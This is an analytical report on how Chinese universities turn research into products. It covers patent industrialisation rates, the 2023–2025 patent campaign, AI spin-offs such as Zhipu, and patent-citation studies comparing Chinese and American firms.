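The most common worry in the patent office's survey was that companies won't want the inventions. This is a problem for the people who look for buyers and test whether a method works outside the laboratory. In 2022, 50.8 per cent of all universities and 86 per cent of the leading ones had an office for transferring patents.

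Official totals for these offices differ. According to Science and Technology Daily's *Tech Commercialization Soars to New Heights* (2026), universities and institutes had 2,364 transfer institutions at the end of 2024, 21 per cent more than in 2020. Xinhua's *China intensifies efforts to translate scientific breakthroughs into industrial strength* (2026) reports that a science ministry official put the total at just over 1,000 in February 2026. The smaller number may be a count of parent institutions rather than offices. The Japanese agency reports that 1,038 universities and institutes had dedicated transfer organisations by the end of 2023, with 17,881 staff, or about 17 each.

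A proof-of-concept project is a small trial of whether a research result works in realistic conditions. For the railway team, this might mean running the network on a month of footage from a working line, with rain, dirt and bad lighting. Pilot-scale testing comes next, and would put the cameras on a few trains to check cost and reliability. Research grants usually end before this stage, and companies are reluctant to pay for it because many trials fail.

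The education ministry has set up regional transfer centres in areas including Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze delta and the Pearl River delta. Wang (2026) reported in *China to boost academic tech commercialization* that in two years the centres built more than 50 shared platforms, hired nearly 400 specialists and ran more than 270 proof-of-concept projects. The vice minister of education, Du Jiangfeng, credited these projects with over 450 start-ups. There were more start-ups than projects, so either some projects produced several companies or the total includes companies that the centres helped in other ways. The number of start-ups that have made sales would be a better test of the centres.

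University alumni are another source of money. Alumni of Tianjin University run a fund that manages nearly 10 billion yuan and has invested since 2019 in companies founded by the university's students, staff and graduates, according to *Tianjin fund bridges lab-to-market gap for university startups* (2026). The fund buys shares directly and invests through other funds. Its founding partner, Liu Yi, looks at how distinctive a technology is, how hard it would be to copy and how long it will take to reach the market.

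The fund's best-known success is Yunyao Aerospace, a weather satellite company that won the university's entrepreneurship competition in 2019. It has since launched more than 40 satellites and is valued at around 2.5 billion yuan. Most of the fund's projects are in fields where Tianjin is strong, such as precision instruments, chemical engineering and new materials, so its record is limited evidence about AI. Liu believes the hardest part of conversion is the gap between scientists and entrepreneurs, not the technology.

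### How many university patents end up in products?

The industrialisation rate covers only patents in force, and a patent counts whether its owner or a licensee makes the product. The official rates combine every field of science and engineering, so there is no separate rate for AI. They also don't measure how long conversion takes.

The 2022 figures come from a survey in which the patent office sent 18,000 questionnaires to patent owners in 24 provinces and 48,000 about individual patents, and got more than 80 per cent of them back. Universities reported using 3.9 per cent of their invention patents in products, up from 3 per cent a year earlier. The rate was 4.4 per cent for leading universities, 0.9 per cent for vocational colleges and 48.1 per cent for companies.

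Gu (2026) reported in *去年我国企业发明专利产业化率达54%* that companies' industrialisation rate for invention patents had risen to 54 per cent by 2025. But the 2025 survey covered only companies, with a sample of 13,000 firms and 40,000 of their patents in 27 provinces, according to the patent office's notice. The university figure of 10.1 per cent must therefore come from another source, most likely the records of a national campaign to put patents to use.

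The State Council launched its patent action plan for 2023 to 2025 in October 2023. The plan's main task for universities was to review their existing patents, a process the patent office and other ministries set out in *高校和科研机构存量专利盘活工作方案* (2024). Inventors or university committees assessed each patent's technical maturity and market prospects, entered the promising ones on a national platform and marked patents already in use. The platform sent the promising patents to companies in matching industries, and the patent office compiled industrialisation rates every quarter.

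By the end of the three-year plan, more than 2,700 universities and institutes had examined 1.349 million patents, and the platform had matched 680,000 of them with 460,000 companies, according to China IP News' *A Data Snapshot of China's Special Action Plan for Patent Commercialization* (2026). The institutions put roughly 80,000 invention patents into use over the three years. At the end of 2025, the industrialisation rate was 10.1 per cent for universities and 17.2 per cent for research institutes.

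The main figures don't share a denominator:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | How officials got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% (2022) | University invention patents in products | Sampled patents in force at the end of 2021 | Survey |
| 10.1% (end of 2025) | University invention patents in products | University invention patents, probably those on the platform | Probably universities' own entries |
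| 54.0% (2025) | Companies' invention patents in products | Sampled patents in force at the end of 2024 | Survey of firms |
| 680,000 | Invention patents judged promising | 893,000 invention patents at the end of 2023 | Stocktake |
| 80,000 | Invention patents brought into use, 2023 to 2025 | None, since this is a total over three years | Campaign records |

Universities rated 680,000 of the patents in the stocktake as promising, which is about 76 per cent of the 893,000 invention patents that Economic Daily says it covered. The share falls to half if it is calculated from the full total of 1.349 million, but that total includes utility models and designs, which are lesser kinds of patent. A share of 76 per cent is very high when perhaps one in ten of these patents reaches a product. The universities were judging their own work and had little to gain from calling it worthless.

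"Matched" means only that the platform sent a company patents from that company's industry. By March 2025, the platform had sent out about 940,000 patents of all types, companies and institutions had been in contact 88,000 times, and companies had sent 26,000 messages about working together. Some of the 80,000 patents in use surely found a buyer through these contacts, but others would have found one anyway.

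### Did the rate really more than double?

The totals are consistent with a large rise in the share of university patents in use. Universities held 794,000 invention patents at the end of 2023, according to Xinhua's *China Promotes Patent Industrialization in Universities, Research Institutions* (2024). At the 2022 rate, about 31,000 of those would have been in products. If universities accounted for most of the 80,000 patents that came into use during the campaign, the total would be around 100,000, or roughly 10 per cent of a stock that has since grown to perhaps a million.

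The calculation shows only that the official numbers are consistent with each other. They could all be too high if universities were quick to mark patents as used, and the stocktake gave them reasons to do so. Each province's results count towards its assessment under the campaign, and the central government uses them as a main basis for handing out money. The patent office makes random checks, but checking whether a licensee really sells a product takes far more work than checking whether a contract exists.

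A sudden jump also looks odd given earlier survey results. The patent office's broader "implementation rate" includes patents that universities have licensed, sold or exchanged for shares, even if no product has appeared. For universities, this rate was 15.1 per cent in 2018, 14.1 in 2019, 16.2 in 2020, 13.8 in 2021 and 16.9 in 2022. The rate shows no clear trend, although these years followed the 2015 law and included the start of the ownership pilots. Over the same period, the share of university patents under licence rose from 2.3 to 7.9 per cent.

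There are good reasons to expect some improvement after 2022. The campaign gave every university a list of its patents and a deadline, which the earlier reforms had not done. It also told universities to assess an invention's prospects before applying for a patent, stop subsidising applications and phase out bonuses for granted patents. The rate would rise if the total included fewer patents with no real prospects.

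Repeating the 2022 survey, with the same questions and a fresh sample of university patents, would be a fair test of the campaign's figure. A rate near 10 per cent would make that figure much more convincing. The declaration system for state-funded projects could also help, because it will let researchers link a patent to the grant that funded it.

### Why contract values say little about use

Officials often cite the value of technology contracts as evidence of faster conversion. Their total value rose from 2.83 trillion yuan in 2020 to 6.84 trillion in 2024, according to a State Council report to the legislature that China Daily summarised in *China accelerates commercialization of scientific achievements* (2025). These contracts include development, consulting and services, and most are between companies. Universities and institutes accounted for only 226.9 billion yuan in 2024, or 3.3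 per cent.

Even that smaller sum is mostly for commissioned work rather than inventions universities already had. In 2024 companies commissioned 201.1 billion yuan of development, consulting and service work from universities and institutes. This is probably part of the 226.9 billion, which would leave only about 26 billion for selling, licensing or investing existing results. Custom software that a university writes for a factory is useful and may go straight into use, but the contract doesn't measure how many laboratory findings reach the market.

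Contracts involving patents were worth 1.18 trillion yuan in 2025, up 18.8 per cent from 2024, according to China IP News. That implies about 1 trillion yuan in 2024, roughly 15 per cent of all technology contracts.

Contract values can include money that hasn't been paid. Universities and institutes signed contracts worth 205.4 billion yuan in 2023 and received 135.3 billion, according to the Japanese agency. Some of the difference will arrive in later years, and some won't arrive if projects fail. The institutions report these figures themselves in an annual online form for the science ministry. In its instructions for the 2024 figures, *科技部办公厅 财政部办公厅关于开展2024年度科技成果转化年度统计调查工作的通知* (2025), the ministry asks supervising departments to check the returns strictly. The form also covers major hospitals.

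A company that buys a patent may never use it. In the 2022 survey, companies had put 21.3 per cent of the patents they had bought into products, less than half the rate for company patents overall. Nine out of ten bought patents had cost less than 100,000 yuan. For 53.1 per cent of them, companies said one purpose was to pass reviews, qualify for an official status, apply for projects or support staff promotions.

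### Why are the rates low?

Officials mostly blame the people and institutions between universities and companies. Hu Wenhui, a deputy head of the patent office, cited researchers with little commercial vision, long and risky transfers that weaken incentives, a shortage of transfer specialists and an inefficient transfer system (Xinhua, *China Completes Patent Screening at Universities, Research Institutions to Enhance Commercialization*, 2026). Economic Daily reports that officials also say some patents are poor or don't suit companies' needs, and others need more development before a firm could use them.

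The evidence in the 2022 survey points most strongly to a lack of demand. Patents that universities developed with a company, with the university as first-named owner, had an industrialisation rate of 17.8 per cent, more than four times the university average. These projects started with a company that wanted the result. Companies choose to join promising projects, so cooperation itself may explain only part of the difference. Once in production, joint patents earned an average of 5.29 million yuan each, compared with 4.21 million for all university patents in use.

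Small companies, which the government would most like to see using university patents, often lack the means to do so. Of the smallest firms surveyed, 48.9 per cent said they lacked the money, equipment or premises to turn patents into products, compared with 22.4 per cent of large firms. Besides paying a licence fee, the railway equipment maker would have to buy cameras, test them and persuade a railway operator to trust them.

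The right rate for universities may be well below the companies' 54 per cent. Companies mostly patent things they plan to make, and don't have to find a buyer first. Even so, they leave nearly half of their patents out of products, and keep 34.4 per cent of those unused patents as a long-term reserve. University researchers, by contrast, are supposed to explore ideas that may come to nothing. Patents also seem to matter less in software, the group to which most AI companies belong. Companies in software and IT services used only 32.6 per cent of their invention patents in 2022, the lowest rate of the industries that the patent office singled out, while makers of general machinery used 53.5 per cent.

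According to an official statement in 2019, less than 10 per cent of state-funded research results reached the market. This figure can't be used as a baseline for the later ones, because not all research results are patents, and state funds also go to institutes and companies.

Comparisons with other countries are difficult for the same reason. In a 2020 survey, the European Patent Office found that European universities and public research organisations commercially used roughly a third of the inventions for which they had sought European patents. That figure counts licences and sales as use, so the closest Chinese equivalent is the 2022 implementation rate of 16.9 per cent, about half as high, rather than the 3.9 per cent figure. European patents are also expensive, which gives universities there a strong reason to apply only for inventions they expect someone to want.

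## How do university laboratories produce AI companies?

University researchers who can't find a buyer for their work, or don't want one, can form a spin-off. Spin-offs rely more on the university's people than on its patents, so they hardly show up in the figures on patent use. China's best-documented AI spin-off is Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it in June 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first developer of large language models to list in Hong Kong.

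Zhipu fits the common view that Chinese AI companies grow out of university laboratories. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI company, fits it much less well, because a hedge fund paid for it and universities mainly supplied it with graduates.

### From a Tsinghua research group to a chatbot

The Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua's computer science department worked on knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts and the links between them. Two of its professors, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, were among the five people with doctorates who set up Zhipu with 10 million yuan of registered capital. Tang held 22 per cent of the shares and Li 4 per cent. Liu Debing, now the chairman, controlled a partnership that held another 49 per cent. Most of the rest belonged to a venture capital firm and a technology-transfer company.

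Knowledge-graph products brought in Zhipu's first steady income. Meanwhile, its researchers had begun work on the General Language Model, or GLM. Some language models at the time were good at writing because they read text from left to right and predicted the next word, while others were good at understanding because they looked at the words on both sides of a gap. To train GLM, engineers remove a stretch of text, let the model read what is on both sides, and have it write the missing part word by word. With this method, one model could do both jobs reasonably well.

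Tang's group published the method in March 2021. The paper's first author, Du Zhengxiao, went on to work at Zhipu. Another author, Yang Zhilin, later founded Moonshot AI, which is now one of Zhipu's main rivals.

In 2021 Zhipu trained a GLM with 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In August 2022 it finished one with 130 billion and released it with open weights. It released its first chatbot, ChatGLM, in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later that year its consumer app, Qingyan, was one of the first in China to complete the filing for generative AI.

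Part of this history did involve a formal transfer of technology. In 2021 a firm called Beijing Innovation Zhiyuan acquired 5 per cent of Zhipu in exchange for intellectual property that valuers put at 20.37 million yuan. Zhiyuan is the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Tang led a large-model project, so the academy was probably behind the deal. In August 2025 the firm sold part of its stake for 80 million yuan, at about 12.5 times the 2021 price per share.

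The 2021 deal was worth more than 50 times the average patent contract that Chinese universities signed in 2024, but less than half a per cent of the 4.4 billion yuan that Zhipu spent on research and development from 2022 to mid-2025. The people who moved with the transferred property probably mattered far more than the property itself, though nobody estimated their value.

### City governments arrived late

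Zhipu raised 8.36 billion yuan before its listing. Most of the early money came from venture capital firms, followed by big private companies such as Meituan, Ant Group and Tencent. Between November 2024 and May 2025, funds owned or mostly financed by city and district governments invested 3.6 billion yuan, or 43 per cent of the total.

| Government behind the fund | Invested (million yuan) | Round closed |
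|---|---|---|
| Beijing city | 200 | November 2024 |
| Haidian district, Beijing | 500 | December 2024 |
| Daxing district, Beijing | 300 | December 2024 |
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | 950 | December 2024 |
| Zhuhai | 500 | May 2025 |
| Hangzhou | 350 | May 2025 |
| Chengdu high-tech zone | 300 | May 2025 |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | 500 | May 2025 |

These governments seem to have been buying a local presence as well as shares. Zhipu set up a Tianjin subsidiary in October 2024 with 950 million yuan of registered capital, the same amount the Tianjin fund invested two months later. A Beijing subsidiary set up in September 2024 has 300 million yuan of registered capital, which matches the Daxing investment. Zhipu also has subsidiaries in Zhuhai, Hangzhou, Chengdu and Shanghai. The amounts could match by chance, but they would also fit the guidance funds' local-investment quotas. Arenal and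 colleagues found that competition between regional clusters for talent and capital was advancing Chinese AI.

The eight funds held about 16 per cent of Zhipu just before the listing. The founders and the staff partnerships, which vote together, held 33 per cent and kept control. So Zhipu is a private company with a lot of state money, most of which came after it had built a 130-billion-parameter model and a popular chatbot. The state contributed more to the early work by funding Tsinghua.

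In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on its Entity List, despite the company's state backing. The listing requires suppliers to get a licence before selling them controlled American technology, including advanced chips.

### Zhipu's listing, income and losses

Zhipu began preparing to list on 31 March 2025, when it signed an agreement with the investment bank CICC, as Chang and Li (2025) reported in *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO*. Trading began on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. The company raised HK$4.35 billion and set aside about 70 per cent of it for research on large models. Its first-day value was more than HK$52.8 billion, according to *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), a press release from Cyberport, the Hong Kong technology park where Zhipu has an office.

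| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Research and development (million yuan) | Net loss (million yuan) | Revenue from on-site installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | about 140 | 95.5% |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | about 790 | 90.4% |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | about 2,950 | 84.5% |
| First half of 2025 | 191 | 1,595 | 2,360 | 84.8% |
| First half of 2026 | 954 | 2,130 | 2,070 | 13.5% |

Until 2025 Zhipu earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own computers. This project work resembles the custom development that companies commission from universities, and it grows slowly because each new customer needs engineers. That changed in the first half of 2026, and customers now mostly use Zhipu's models over the internet and pay by the amount of text processed. Revenue from this service rose more than 27-fold in a year to 830 million yuan, mainly because programmers' coding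 tools process so much text, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026).

Zhipu's net loss shrank, but its adjusted loss, which excludes share awards and changes in the book value of financial instruments, grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan. Gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan over the year, while research spending rose by about 540 million. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that half-year revenue was about 30 per cent below analysts' average forecast.

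Sales have since grown very quickly. Managers said that revenue in August 2026, multiplied by 12, came to $1.6 billion. This implies about 900 million yuan that month, nearly as much as in the whole first half. If sales held at that level for the rest of the year, 2026 revenue would be around 6 billion yuan. Analysts expected 5 billion yuan, and an adjusted profit by 2028, according to a J.P. Morgan note cited in The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). One month's sales are an unreliable guide to a full year's, especially during a price war. Anthropic's annualised revenue was more than $65 billion in July, about 40 times Zhipu's.

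Investors have been much more enthusiastic about Zhipu than its accounts justify. Its shares sold at HK$116.20 in January, reached HK$2,980 on 22 June and closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August. Wu and Singh reported in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that the company also wants to sell 2 to 8 per cent of its share capital in Shanghai.

China's state news agency presented the listings of Zhipu and MiniMax, another model developer, as examples of "China speed", according to a summary by Chinascope (*Xinhua*, 2026). Zhipu took six and a half years from registration to its stock market listing, which is quick but not much quicker than the previous generation of AI companies, one of which took about seven.

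### How earlier spin-offs fared

Liu Qingfeng, then a doctoral student at the University of Science and Technology of China, founded iFlytek in Hefei in 1999 with others from the university's speech laboratory. The company sold software that turned text into speech, and later speech into text. It listed in Shenzhen in 2008, nine years after its founding. In 2024 it had revenue of more than 23 billion yuan and a profit of roughly 560 million, a thin margin for a software company. Schools and local governments are important customers.

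SenseTime came out of Tang Xiao'ou's laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. In 2014 the laboratory reported that its face recognition software had beaten people on a standard test, and that October Tang and his colleagues incorporated the company. By 2020 it was the largest AI software company in Asia by revenue, according to a Frost & Sullivan ranking cited in its listing prospectus. It listed in Hong Kong in December 2021. Revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to about 3.8 billion in 2024, when the company lost more than 4 billion.

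SenseTime had the stronger laboratory result but still ran into trouble, partly because governments cut back on the surveillance and smart-city projects that had made up much of its sales. American sanctions hurt it too, although the United States put iFlytek on the same sanctions list in October 2019. Face recognition also became easier for competitors to copy. iFlytek grew more slowly and found customers in more fields. Two companies are too few to support a general rule, but SenseTime's research lead gave it only a few good years.

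Zhipu now faces a similar risk. Its models compete with those of much richer companies, and a rival's new release can end any lead within weeks. But its shift to pay-per-use sales leaves it less dependent on government projects than SenseTime was.

### DeepSeek and the limits of the spin-off story

In *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (August 2024), the American technology think tank ITIF traced China's top four generative AI start-ups to Tsinghua University. Zhipu came directly from a Tsinghua laboratory, and Tsinghua staff or alumni founded Moonshot, Baichuan and MiniMax. The report mentioned DeepSeek only as a new name on a leaderboard. Five months later, DeepSeek became famous worldwide when it released its reasoning model R1.

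DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund rather than a university laboratory. Liang Wenfeng, an engineering graduate of Zhejiang University, had made money with the fund, High-Flyer, which uses machine learning to trade shares. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export, and in 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek to build general AI models with them. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek in its early years. State-backed institutions joined a huge funding round in October 2026, long after DeepSeek's main breakthroughs.

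Universities still mattered to DeepSeek because they trained its staff. Liang preferred recent graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities to experienced engineers, and often took them on first as interns. Some kept ties to their universities. In February 2025, for example, researchers from DeepSeek and Peking University jointly published a method that lets models process long texts with less computation.

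The Tsinghua links in ITIF's list also vary widely in strength. Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, is a Tsinghua graduate who had run a search engine company for many years. According to the chapter *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure* in MiniMax's listing prospectus, "a group of engineers" founded the company in 2022. Its chief, Yan Junjie, came from SenseTime, a spin-off of the previous generation, so MiniMax owes at least as much to SenseTime as to Tsinghua. Having a Tsinghua graduate in charge does not by itself make a business a Tsinghua company, since the university's graduates run businesses of all kinds.

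Of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, Zhipu is the only clear laboratory spin-off. Moonshot is a borderline case, because its founder, Yang, had studied and taught at Tsinghua but started the company separately. Alibaba and ByteDance built their models in house, and DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund. All of these companies draw on a supply of well-trained young researchers. Spin-offs are one way to organise such people, and are useful for professors without a rich employer, but China would probably have strong AI companies without them.

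University research still mattered. ITIF found that five of the ten organisations that published most on generative AI in 2023 were Chinese, and all five were academic institutions. The leading American organisations were a mix of universities and companies. When Chinese companies began to build large language models, universities were the obvious place to find people who already understood them.

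### What state-backed institutes add

University groups can invent training methods, but they can rarely afford to train very large models. State-backed institutes fill part of this gap. The science ministry and Beijing's city government helped set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Tang Jie led its Wu Dao project, which brought together about 100 researchers from several institutions and in June 2021 produced a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. GLM came from the same network of researchers, and the GLM paper lists both the academy and Tsinghua as affiliations. The academy also released a large collection of Chinese text that other laboratories could use for training.

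The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, has worked closely with SenseTime. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, directed the laboratory until his death in 2023. The laboratory developed the InternLM language models with SenseTime and several universities, and released open-weight versions. It also publishes OpenCompass, a free set of tools for testing models, and trains doctoral students jointly with universities.

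Older institutes have produced companies too. Scientists from the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body founded in 1956, started Zhongke Wenge in 2017. The company builds data analysis and decision software for media, telecoms and government clients, and has served more than 650 customers, according to its Hong Kong listing application. In the application, the company credits the institute's efforts to commercialise its research, which is some evidence that the policy played a part.

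ITIF counted at least 16 local governments, including Shanghai's, that gave companies vouchers for subsidised computing time in large state-run data centres. The vouchers help small firms most, since large ones such as Alibaba and ByteDance can buy their own machines.

Shared models and data probably save start-ups some work, but their effect is hard to measure because anyone can download them without leaving a record. Zhipu is the clearest example of a company that benefited from an institute, since it shared people and probably intellectual property with the Beijing academy. The case that institutes help companies in general is weaker, because DeepSeek became a leading developer using its own chips, and companies such as Alibaba now release open models that compete with anything the institutes offer. The institutes may therefore have mattered most around 2021, when few Chinese companies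 were willing to fund very large models, and may now matter more for training people.

### Professors and students with two jobs

Researchers can work for a company without giving up their university post. The State Council's 2016 rules let staff at state universities and institutes work part time for a firm, or leave to start one and keep their post for up to three years. Li Juanzi still led the Tsinghua group when Zhipu prepared to list, and the company, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, named her as a non-executive director in a December 2025 filing. Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the company's chief scientist.

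Students also move between university laboratories and companies. Zhipu gave 16 full-time interns stakes in one of its staff partnerships. It describes them as algorithm experts, and they write code and help to train models. The company's count of about 500 influential research papers by mid-2025 includes papers by its academic advisers.

Zhipu has in turn invested in other Tsinghua ventures. It bought shares in ModelBest, which builds small language models, and in Shengshu, which makes the Vidu video generator. In 2023 it agreed to pay 73 million yuan for the remaining 95 per cent of Lingxin, a chatbot company. Lingxin's founder, the Tsinghua professor Huang Minlie, was one of the sellers. ITIF sees these links as a continuous cycle of innovation and growth, but they could also mean that a small group of people who know each other is deciding which ideas get money.

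Joint work between universities and firms has produced some good results. In 2024 a model from Stanford University was found to be suspiciously similar to one that ModelBest had built with a Tsinghua laboratory, which suggests that the original was a strong model. In 2025 Transwarp, a Shanghai data software company, won a national AI prize for a joint project with Fudan University, according to *History, Development and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of its listing prospectus. Prizes and well-known cases overstate the benefits of joint projects, because companies don't advertise the ones that failed.

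Critics of such arrangements worry about conflicts of interest. At the end of August 2026, Li's direct stake in Zhipu was worth about HK$4 billion and Tang's about HK$32 billion. A professor in this position may steer students towards questions that help the company, or hold back a result that would help a competitor. There is no public evidence that either of them has done so, and Zhipu has released more than 50 open models, so it has hardly kept the group's work to itself. But these stakes are worth far more than any salary a university can pay, and a university that relies on its professors' good judgement has little protection if that judgement fails.

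The other common worry is that companies draw away the people who do basic research and teach the next generation at universities. Part-time posts reduce this loss because the professor stays at the university. They also make the loss harder to see, since someone who spends four days a week on a company is still on the university's staff list. The loss may be greatest among doctoral students, who can earn far more at DeepSeek or ByteDance than in a junior academic post.

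Researchers could test both worries by comparing the publication records of laboratories whose heads founded AI companies with those of similar laboratories whose heads did not, covering the five years before and after the founding. If the founders' groups published less theory, or their students left earlier, that would support the critics. Higher output would suggest that the companies' money and computing made up for the lost time.

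### Universities' agreements with firms in 2026

Universities are now trying to build links with companies into their courses. In September 2026 Central South University in Changsha opened a separate School of Artificial Intelligence, with the university's president as its first dean. It signed student training partnerships with 13 firms, including iFlytek, China Mobile and the robot maker Unitree, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Elite Universities Double Down on AI Leadership as Global Educators Race* (2026). It also made cooperation and donation agreements with a provincial broadcaster and a maker of cutting tools.

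At the same event, the school and the Xiangjiang Laboratory, a regional research institute, released a model for controlling robots and a dataset of more than 110,000 robot body designs. A robot company could use either without signing an agreement. The training partnerships are meant to supply it with graduates who know how to use them.

Agreements of this kind are easy to announce, so the number of partners is weak evidence of what they do. Central South could show whether its partnerships work by publishing how many students each firm trains and where they go after they graduate. A cutting-tool maker may gain more from hiring ten engineers from the university who can put a vision model on its production line than from many licences.

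## What do patents show about firms' use of public research?

The industrialisation rate misses companies that read a university's work and build something of their own, but their patents may still reveal the connection, because they cite earlier patents and share technical terms with earlier papers. Two studies from 2026 look for these links in millions of Chinese patents. The first contains evidence that Chinese private firms build on university patents less readily than American companies do, although its authors conclude almost the opposite. The second finds that Chinese inventors increasingly draw on science produced in China. Patents are a weaker guide to AI than to most technologies, because AI researchers often publish a method or release its code without patenting anything.

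### How to find an AI patent

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI, so Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a classifier to find AI patents from their text. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patents, and trained it further on examples that researchers at the American patent office had labelled by hand. The classifier checks each patent against subfields such as computer vision, speech and machine learning, and counts it as AI if it fits at least one.

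The economists tested the classifier on labelled American patents that had not been used to train it. Of the patents it marked as AI, 97 per cent were correct, and it found 91 per cent of the AI patents in the test. The American patent office's own classifier scored about 40 and 38 per cent on the same two measures.

They then applied it to English versions of 5.4 million Chinese invention patents granted between 2010 and 2023, and it marked about 652,000 as AI. They had no hand-labelled Chinese patents, so the error rate in China is unknown. Their indirect checks are encouraging. Compared with other Chinese patents, those marked as AI cite American AI patents far more and share more vocabulary with them.

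China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023, nearly four times the American total of 48,197. Five of the ten largest owners of Chinese AI patents are universities, including Zhejiang and Tsinghua, while the ten largest owners of American AI patents are all companies.

### What a citation propensity is

A raw count of citations would be misleading, because a group that owns more patents would collect more citations even if inventors chose patents at random. Fang and colleagues correct for this with a score called citation propensity. They take the share of one group's citations that go to another group, and divide it by the share of all patents that the other group owns. They then rescale the results so that each citing group's scores add up to 1:

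$$r_{ij} = \frac{\text{share of } i\text{'s citations that go to } j}{\text{share of patents that } j \text{ owns}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{r_{ij}}{\sum_k r_{ik}}$$

Here *i* is the citing group, *j* is the group it cites, and *k* runs over all the groups. In an imaginary country, universities own 20 per cent of patents and companies own 80 per cent, and 10 per cent of companies' citations go to university patents. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.5 for universities and 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125 for companies. Rescaling gives scores of 0.31 for universities and 0.69 for companies. The universities' score therefore differs from their share of citations, which is 10 per cent.

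The scores for AI patents are:

| Who is citing | Research institutions | Private firms | State-owned firms | Score for each group if there were no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese research institutions | 0.596 | 0.171 | 0.233 | 0.333 |
| Chinese private firms | 0.212 | 0.467 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Chinese state-owned firms | 0.229 | 0.274 | 0.497 | 0.333 |
| American research institutions | 0.898 | 0.102 (all companies) | – | 0.5 |
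| American companies | 0.475 | 0.525 (all companies) | – | 0.5 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese private firms are more likely to build on inventions from the state sector than on those of other private firms. They base this on the firms' combined score of 0.533 for research institutions and state-owned firms, compared with 0.467 for other private firms.

The sum does not support this, because it compares two state groups with one private group. A firm with no preference would score 0.333 for each group, or 0.667 for the two state groups together. The actual sum is lower, so private firms cite state-sector patents less than their number would predict. A private firm is 45 per cent as likely to cite a given research institution's patent as a given private firm's, and 69 per cent as likely to cite a given state-owned firm's. Any correct average for the whole state sector must lie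 between those two figures.

The scores count against the view that universities patent only to collect subsidies, since private firms would then have little reason to cite university patents. But Chinese private firms' score for research institutions seems to be about the same in AI (0.212) as in other fields (0.207). Their score for state-owned firms differs more, at 0.321 in AI and 0.287 in other fields.

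### Are American universities an ivory tower?

Fang and colleagues describe American universities as "intellectual enclaves" whose patents are cited mostly by other universities, and contrast them with China's close links between universities and industry. They base this on the 0.898 in the table. But that figure is about which patents American universities cite, and which patents companies cite matters more for turning research into products.

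American companies score 0.475 for citing research institutions' patents, close to the 0.5 that would mean no preference. They are about 90 per cent as likely to cite a given institution's patent as a given company's. Chinese private firms are 45 per cent as likely to cite a given institution's patent as a given private firm's, and 66 per cent as likely to cite it as a given state-owned firm's. This suggests that American companies use university patents more readily than Chinese private firms do.

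Even the 0.898 is consistent with companies making most of the citations to research institutions' patents. If American research institutions owned 5 per cent of all patents, and every patent made the same number of citations, the institutions would send about a third of their citations to each other and two thirds to companies. Companies would make nearly three quarters of the citations that the institutions' patents received. The true ownership share may differ, but at 10 per cent companies would still make more than 60 per cent of those citations.

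Part of the contrast between China and the United States holds up. Chinese research institutions are 3.5 times as likely to cite a given research institution's patent as a given private firm's, while American institutions are nearly nine times as likely. Chinese universities therefore seem to pay more attention to industrial inventions than American universities do, perhaps because companies commission so much of the Chinese universities' work.

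Citations between patents also leave out papers, where most university research appears. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) examined 6.6 million citations from companies' patents to scientific publications in all fields. Of these, 2 per cent were to the company's own papers, 18 per cent were to outside research that built on those papers, and 80 per cent were to other outside research.

Papers cite patents much less often than patents cite papers. Li and Bu (2026), in *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles*, found that only 746 of 189,073 biomedical papers involving AI (0.4 per cent) cited a patent. Researchers evidently follow their field by reading papers. If a company's engineers do the same, counts of patents citing patents may omit what they learned from university research.

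### Do companies follow universities into new fields?

Companies filed 70 per cent of Chinese AI patent applications and research institutions 22 per cent, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025). The study sorted these patents by technical category, such as machine tools or health data. When institutions filed more AI patents in a category, companies filed more in the same category over the next three years. Patents filed by individuals did not predict later company patents, which makes it less likely that the pattern came from AI spreading into every category at once. A government programme that paid universities first and companies later could still produce the same pattern.

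In *The network advantage*, Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Chinese region files more AI patents when its research partners do. They used 176,441 AI papers from 2006 to 2020 to map which of 26 regions wrote papers together. Strong regions tend to choose strong partners, which would create a correlation even if the partners learned nothing from each other. To correct for this, they predicted each pair's collaboration partly from how many elite universities founded before 1966 each region had per person.

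One study found that when AI patenting among a region's partners rose by 10 per cent, the region's own AI patenting rose by about 0.5 per cent. The effect was small, only just distinguishable from zero, and concentrated almost entirely in regions where private firms did most of the high-tech research. Regions dominated by state-owned or foreign firms gained almost nothing from similar links.

This fits the idea that private firms are the best at turning public research into inventions. However, the correction is valid only if old elite universities affect a region's patents solely through research links. Chinese universities are among the largest owners of AI patents, so some of the measured gain may come from universities patenting their own work.

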